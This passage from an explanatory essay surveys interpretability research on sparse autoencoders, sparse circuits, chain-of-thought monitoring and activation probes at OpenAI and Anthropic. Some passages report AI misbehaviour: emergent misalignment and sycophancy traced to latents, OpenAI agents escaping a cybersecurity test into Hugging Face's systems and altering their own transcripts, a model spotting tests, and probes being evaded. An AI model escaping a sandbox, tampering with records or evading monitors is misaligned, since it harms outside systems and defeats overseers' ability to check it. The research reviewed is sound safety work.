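OpenAI thought fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. Sixteen million is less than 2% of even one billion. Extending the fitted law to a trillion latents at k = 32 gives an error of about 0.22, close to the floor, but a trillion is so far beyond OpenAI's data that the estimate means little.

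The autoencoder also covered only one point in GPT-4, so it could show that a concept was present there, but not how earlier layers had computed it or what later layers did with it. Gao and colleagues suspected that excerpts of 64 tokens were too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

### Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude

Sixteen days before OpenAI's post, Anthropic published similar work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

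| | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Five-sixths of the way through | Middle |
| Method for sparsity | TopK | ReLU with an L1 penalty |
| Largest autoencoder | 16 million latents | 34 million latents |
| Dead latents in the largest | 7% | About 65% |
| Reported quality | Loss of a model with 10% of the compute | At least 65% of variance explained |

OpenAI's autoencoder had less than half as many latents as Anthropic's but more live ones, about 15 million against 12 million. OpenAI's training method was better at keeping latents alive, but Anthropic published much more about what its latents do. One Anthropic latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Anthropic strengthened this latent to make a chatbot that kept bringing up the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found latents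 related to deception, sycophancy and security flaws in code, but warned against reading too much into them, since a model can represent the idea of lying without lying.

Labels were a problem for Anthropic too. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge latent usually activates on input unrelated to the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples creates false confidence. Templeton and colleagues had themselves reported that it activates more weakly on other bridges and monuments.

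### Do the latents help with real tasks?

By 2025, other researchers had tested sparse autoencoders on monitoring and steering, the two uses OpenAI had in mind, and the results were mostly disappointing.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of sparse autoencoders and linear probes for detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, an open Google model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples. The researchers expected the probe to do well on familiar data, but thought a classifier using a few meaningful autoencoder latents might work better on new kinds of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

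Instead, the linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Classifiers using five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but generalized worse. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. These findings, along with other groups' negative results, led the team to deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders.

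Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders more widely, on 113 classification tasks, including cases with scarce data or wrong labels. The autoencoders did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. Wu and colleagues found that prompting and further training both worked better for steering than changing a latent.

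### Comparisons with random autoencoders

A more basic worry is that the usual measures might not show whether an autoencoder has learned anything about the model. Heap and colleagues had already found that latents from language models with random weights can be easy to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead.

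The first test used artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. OpenAI's TopK design recovered 43%, but the features it missed were also mostly rare. This could be a problem for safety work if the concepts that matter most, such as deception, rarely appear in the training text.

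Researchers compared ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 with ones whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points. The constrained versions scored about as well on interpretability (0.88 against 0.90) and on editing facts by changing latents (0.73 against 0.72). TopK autoencoders showed the same pattern on real activations, so their advantage on artificial data did not carry over.

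These results are somewhat weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they look, because the constrained autoencoders could still learn a good deal. Their encoders were free to change, and each decoder direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. It could therefore still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting direction. When the researchers froze the decoder completely, the editing score fell to about 0.55 and the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.57. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method itself. That seems right, and the criticism also applies to some of OpenAI's evidence, since autoencoders with largely random directions can still achieve good reconstruction and have latents that match known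 concepts.

### The defenders' replies

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the DeepMind team's main experiment was a poor test of sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect split of a model's activity into understandable concepts might not help a classifier restricted to a few of them generalize better than an ordinary probe. He thought interpretability would be most useful where nobody has the labelled data needed to train a probe. For example, it may be hard to collect examples that distinguish a model reporting what it believes from one reporting what a person wants to hear.

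A member of the DeepMind team answered that the team had based its decision on more than this experiment. Several other applications had failed, the autoencoders had many known defects, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. If the autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it "should not be this hard to find good use cases". Marks agreed that anyone who had expected a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts should now be much less optimistic, but he had only ever treated sparse autoencoders as a sophisticated form of clustering.

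Another defence is that the negative results come from the wrong kind of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that detection and steering both start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. Many good tools exist for such tasks, and a linear probe has an advantage because it reads the original activations, which contain more information than the reconstruction. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, for example, when studying what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while adding two numbers.

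DeepMind's own experience offers some support for this. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, a flaw they might otherwise have missed. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws with simpler methods, so it is unclear how often sparse autoencoders are the best tool even for discovery. Accepting this defence also means giving up much of what OpenAI hoped for in 2024, since monitoring and steering usually begin with a known concept.

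Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool for characterizing safety-relevant behaviour. Anthropic's researchers typically start with a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, then look for the latents that were active. Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of activations, and many concern only syntax or particular words. The researchers have therefore tried averaging the residual stream over a whole message before training the autoencoder. A language model judge preferred the resulting latents 77% of the time for describing a message completely, but they were less useful for identifying which of ten messages they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the standard latents.

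## What has OpenAI done with interpretability since 2023?

In July 2023, two months after the 2023 post, OpenAI made automated interpretability part of a much larger project when it launched the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far and gave it four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human ability, a more concrete version of the third pillar of the 2022 plan.

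Someone would have to check that this automated researcher was aligned. OpenAI wanted to automate both the search for problematic behaviour and the search for problems inside the model, and it proposed automated interpretability as the tool for the second.

In March 2024 the team released Transformer Debugger, a tool that combined OpenAI's automatically written explanations with its sparse autoencoders. A researcher could investigate why a small model such as GPT-2 small chose one token over another, see which neurons and autoencoder latents contributed, read explanations of them, and switch off neurons or latents to see what changed.

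Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team they had led. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products. OpenAI published its GPT-4 features about three weeks later, in a paper that lists both men as authors and credits the dissolved team's interpretability group.

### Tracing bad behaviour to latents

In 2024, OpenAI hoped that features would help it monitor and steer models. Its researchers got a good opportunity to test this in 2025, after Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment. This happens when developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and it starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects too. Developers can detect the change with ordinary testing, but they can't explain it that way.

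In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the two steps of that study. The researchers first compared the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and kept the latents whose activations had changed most. They then steered the model with each of these latents while it wrote many answers, which a language model graded.

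Several of the latents that controlled the misbehaviour seemed to represent personas, or kinds of character a model can imitate. Wang and colleagues called the most influential one a "toxic persona". This suggests that a model trained on bad advice learns something about the sort of character who gives it, then imitates that character in other contexts. The latents were useful for diagnosis, but further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour without relying on them.

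The approach had two weaknesses. The latents that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and the comparison requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried to fix both problems with attribution, which needs only one model and estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer.

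Ideally, they would replace the model's activity along one latent's direction with its average value and measure how much less likely the answer became. But this takes a separate run for every latent, and their autoencoders typically had two million. Attribution estimates the result for all of them from one gradient, which measures how small changes in the activations would affect the model's loss on the answer:

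δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā is the average vector over many prompts, d is the latent's decoder direction, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. Suppose the activity along d is 6, its average is 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.02. Then δ = 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, so setting the activity back to its average would make the answer about 10% less likely. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the two values, and it can be inaccurate when the rate varies.

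A high δ doesn't show that a latent causes bad behaviour, since the latent might make any fluent answer more likely. The researchers therefore collected pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable, and subtracted each latent's attribution for the acceptable answer from its attribution for the bad one. They averaged the difference over tokens and pairs, took the 100 highest-scoring latents, and tested each by steering. GPT-5 graded the steered answers.

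They tried this on two models:

- The first model had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. The researchers used 35 pairs of answers. The words most closely associated with the top latents included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker".
- The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Here they used 148 pairs.

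In both cases, attribution picked out more latents that changed the model's behaviour than the older method did with its 100 choices. The latents chosen by attribution also had a larger average effect. The researchers found this unsurprising, because attribution is designed to estimate causes.

They were surprised that the same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering a separate, well-behaved model with it increased misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second, the largest effects of any latent tested. They named it the "provocative" feature.

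The latent's name comes mostly from its effect on the output. GPT-5 described the text that activates it most strongly as long political argument and emotionally charged commentary, but described the answers the model gives when steered with it as incendiary and often violent. The 2023 method, which used only the strongest excerpts, might well have produced the explanation "political commentary". OpenAI had conceded in 2023 that its explanations did not cover a neuron's effects, and in this case that would have left out the incendiary and violent answers.

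Dupre la Tour and Mossing make a reasonable case that sparse autoencoders can help find the causes of bad behaviour. Their evidence for steering as a practical remedy is weaker, because they used steering to test causes and did not report whether suppressing the latent harmed the model's other abilities. They compared their chosen latents with random ones, but not with a direction calculated directly from the good and bad answers, a kind of simple baseline that has often matched or beaten sparse autoencoders. Their calculation also ignores the encoder, so it treats the autoencoder as a list of two million candidate directions and doesn't test whether each latent activates at the right times. Still, nobody had asked whether the two behaviours shared a cause, and defenders of sparse autoencoders say the method is best at finding unexpected connections of this kind.

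### Training a model that is easier to read

Both of OpenAI's original methods try to explain a model that has already been trained. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Mossing and four colleagues instead trained models to be easier to understand. The models resemble GPT-2, but training forces the vast majority of their weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few dozen others, compared with thousands in an ordinary network.

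A sparse model limits how many connections exist, unlike the sparse autoencoder in the 2024 work, which limits how many latents are active at once. Sparse connections also make single numbers in the residual stream worth studying. Rotating the stream is harmless in an ordinary model, but in a sparse one it would mix the numbers together and fill in the missing connections, so sparsity favors keeping separate things in separate numbers.

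To test whether this worked, the researchers wrote a set of simple tasks and, for each task, cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could still perform it. They treated smaller circuits as more interpretable.

One task was to close a quotation in Python code. A string that opens with a single quote must end with a single quote, and likewise for double quotes, so the model has to remember how the string began. The circuit does this in four steps:

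1. The model records single quotes in one channel of the residual stream (one of its numbers) and double quotes in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn this into a channel that detects any quote and a channel that distinguishes the two types.
3. Much later, in layer 10, attention finds the earlier quote, ignoring the tokens in between, and copies its type to the last token.
4. The model predicts the matching quote.

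The circuit uses five residual channels, the two neurons, and two attention channels, one to find the opening quote and one to copy its type. It still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections. The researchers can follow the computation from the opening quote to the prediction, which none of the 2023 explanations allowed.

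The task is very simple, and people already knew how to solve it. Circuits for more complex behaviours were harder to explain completely. One such circuit works out the type of a variable called "current". One attention operation copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later one copies the type from there to where the code uses the variable. The researchers could only partly explain this circuit, but their explanation did predict the model's behaviour.

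For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but OpenAI calls the training inefficient and says that dense models are fundamentally more efficient to deploy. It has tried the method only on models far smaller than frontier ones, and much of what even these small models compute is still unexplained. The researchers saw two ways forward, extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or making the training more efficient. The first would matter more for safety in the near term because it would apply to models people use.

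### Should researchers aim for full understanding?

A month later, Gao argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should pursue the long-term goal behind this work, which is to understand neural networks completely, even though less ambitious work has more immediate value. He was giving a personal opinion, not the position of OpenAI's interpretability team.

His first reason is that competing explanations of a model's behaviour may fit that behaviour equally well. A model that is scheming against its developers could behave just like an honest one. Gao compared behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives an incomplete and sometimes misleading picture, whereas a programmer using a proper debugger can quickly spot several wrong assumptions at once.

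The second reason is that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones. If researchers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to predict when it will stop working. Gao compared working without that knowledge to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away.

Gao also thought the field could measure its progress. One test would replace a model's activations with ones simulated from explanations and check that the model still performs well. This is similar to the ablation score from 2023, but more demanding. Another would check that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest versions of such tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He took this to mean there was plenty of room to improve, though it also shows how far the field is from full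 understanding.

To show progress, Gao compared the sparse circuits with a 2022 study of how GPT-2 small works out which person a sentence refers to. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. The sparse models needed only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not quite fair, because his group built new models to be interpretable while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. He also said that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. He hoped the method might lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018, and that studying it would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

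One critic replied that nobody could hold a full understanding of a large model in their head, because the model has absorbed so much detail about the world. Gao might settle for a person being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But a reliable answer would still require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes it. If Gao aimed only for explanations more robust than current ones, the work would be hard to distinguish from pragmatic interpretability work. The critic added that even this weaker aim is difficult, partly because when researchers remove one part of a network, another part can compensate. The critic still wanted ambitious research to continue as part of a wider portfolio.

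A supporter of Gao's position pointed out that if developers using pragmatic methods find an internal signal of bad behaviour and train the model until the signal disappears, they may only teach the model to hide the behaviour. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause. But the supporter was judging the research by whether it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

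This difference in timescale seems to explain much of the dispute. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which favours the pragmatic approach, wrote in December 2025 that most techniques struggle with today's important behaviours, which involve large models acting over long stretches in complex environments (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). Research on sparse circuits is even further from explaining such behaviours. Gao's argument is therefore a good reason to fund ambitious research, but not to expect it to protect the next few generations of models. In practice, OpenAI was pursuing both approaches, and Mossing worked on the sparse circuits and the attribution study.

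### Reading the model's written reasoning

OpenAI's main safety bet was on monitoring its models' written reasoning rather than reverse-engineering their computations. Since o1-preview in 2024, its reasoning models have written out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in words, before answering. A second model can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. In its November 2025 post, OpenAI called this approach immediately useful but brittle, and said that reverse-engineering had so far been less useful but might eventually explain more. A month later, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), it said that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

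In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, called chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training works in new situations. He explained that training rewards a model for the outcome of its reasoning but does not supervise the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought. OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users largely to avoid pressure to supervise it.

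But Pachocki said that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

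The last reason is the strongest argument for looking inside the model, because reasoning that never appears in the text can leave evidence only in the activations and the final behaviour. Pachocki saw great value in combining chain-of-thought monitoring with activation monitoring, by training monitors with direct access to a network's internals, and said OpenAI was actively pursuing this. He also hoped that researchers could make chains of thought easier to monitor again, and expected that confidence in monitoring would increasingly limit AI progress.

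An incident that July had shown both the value and the weakness of written reasoning. OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which had not been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The evaluation group METR investigated using about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts and had succeeded in making small changes in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

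Henry, who builds activation probes, searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own 51-page report and found that neither uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Neither report gives any sign that someone examined the model's internals, although OpenAI had wanted interpretability in 2023 for situations much like this one.

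### What OpenAI uses now

By October 2026, OpenAI was reading activations as part of its routine monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal AI agents. In "Layer 0", classifiers called activation probes read the model's internal activity to check every token it produces, and pass worrying signals on for closer inspection. The later layers are a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

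This partly fulfils OpenAI's 2024 hope of using a model's internals for monitoring, but with a simpler method. A probe doesn't require a sparse autoencoder or a written explanation of any neuron, and it uses little enough compute to run constantly. However, developers have to know what they are looking for, and probes can be evaded. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's recall to zero, though the attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

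Interpretability is less prominent in OpenAI's account of how it tests alignment. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) names three approaches: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a safety report released with the model) describes a more direct use. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. Researchers then steered it away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. According to Henry, the rate of misaligned actions mostly stayed between 0 and 5%, but rose to as much as 8 or 9% with some directions. Random directions had no such effect. The researchers made some of the directions by comparing the model's activity on two sentences, one that called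 a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The perfect score therefore depended partly on the model recognizing the test, which the researchers could not have established from its answers alone.

OpenAI has also sought outside help. In the summer of 2026, as its staff tried to understand the security breaches, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying it. Goodfire turned the offer down, according to Mowshowitz's description of the report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

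The two companies agreed on a smaller arrangement. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

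Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata, who first had the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, is now at Goodfire. The company claims that most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters are now understandable, which would overturn what OpenAI found in GPT-2. Goodfire bases this claim on preliminary audits and one hand-picked part of a trillion-parameter model, and says it has not yet begun full audits at that scale.
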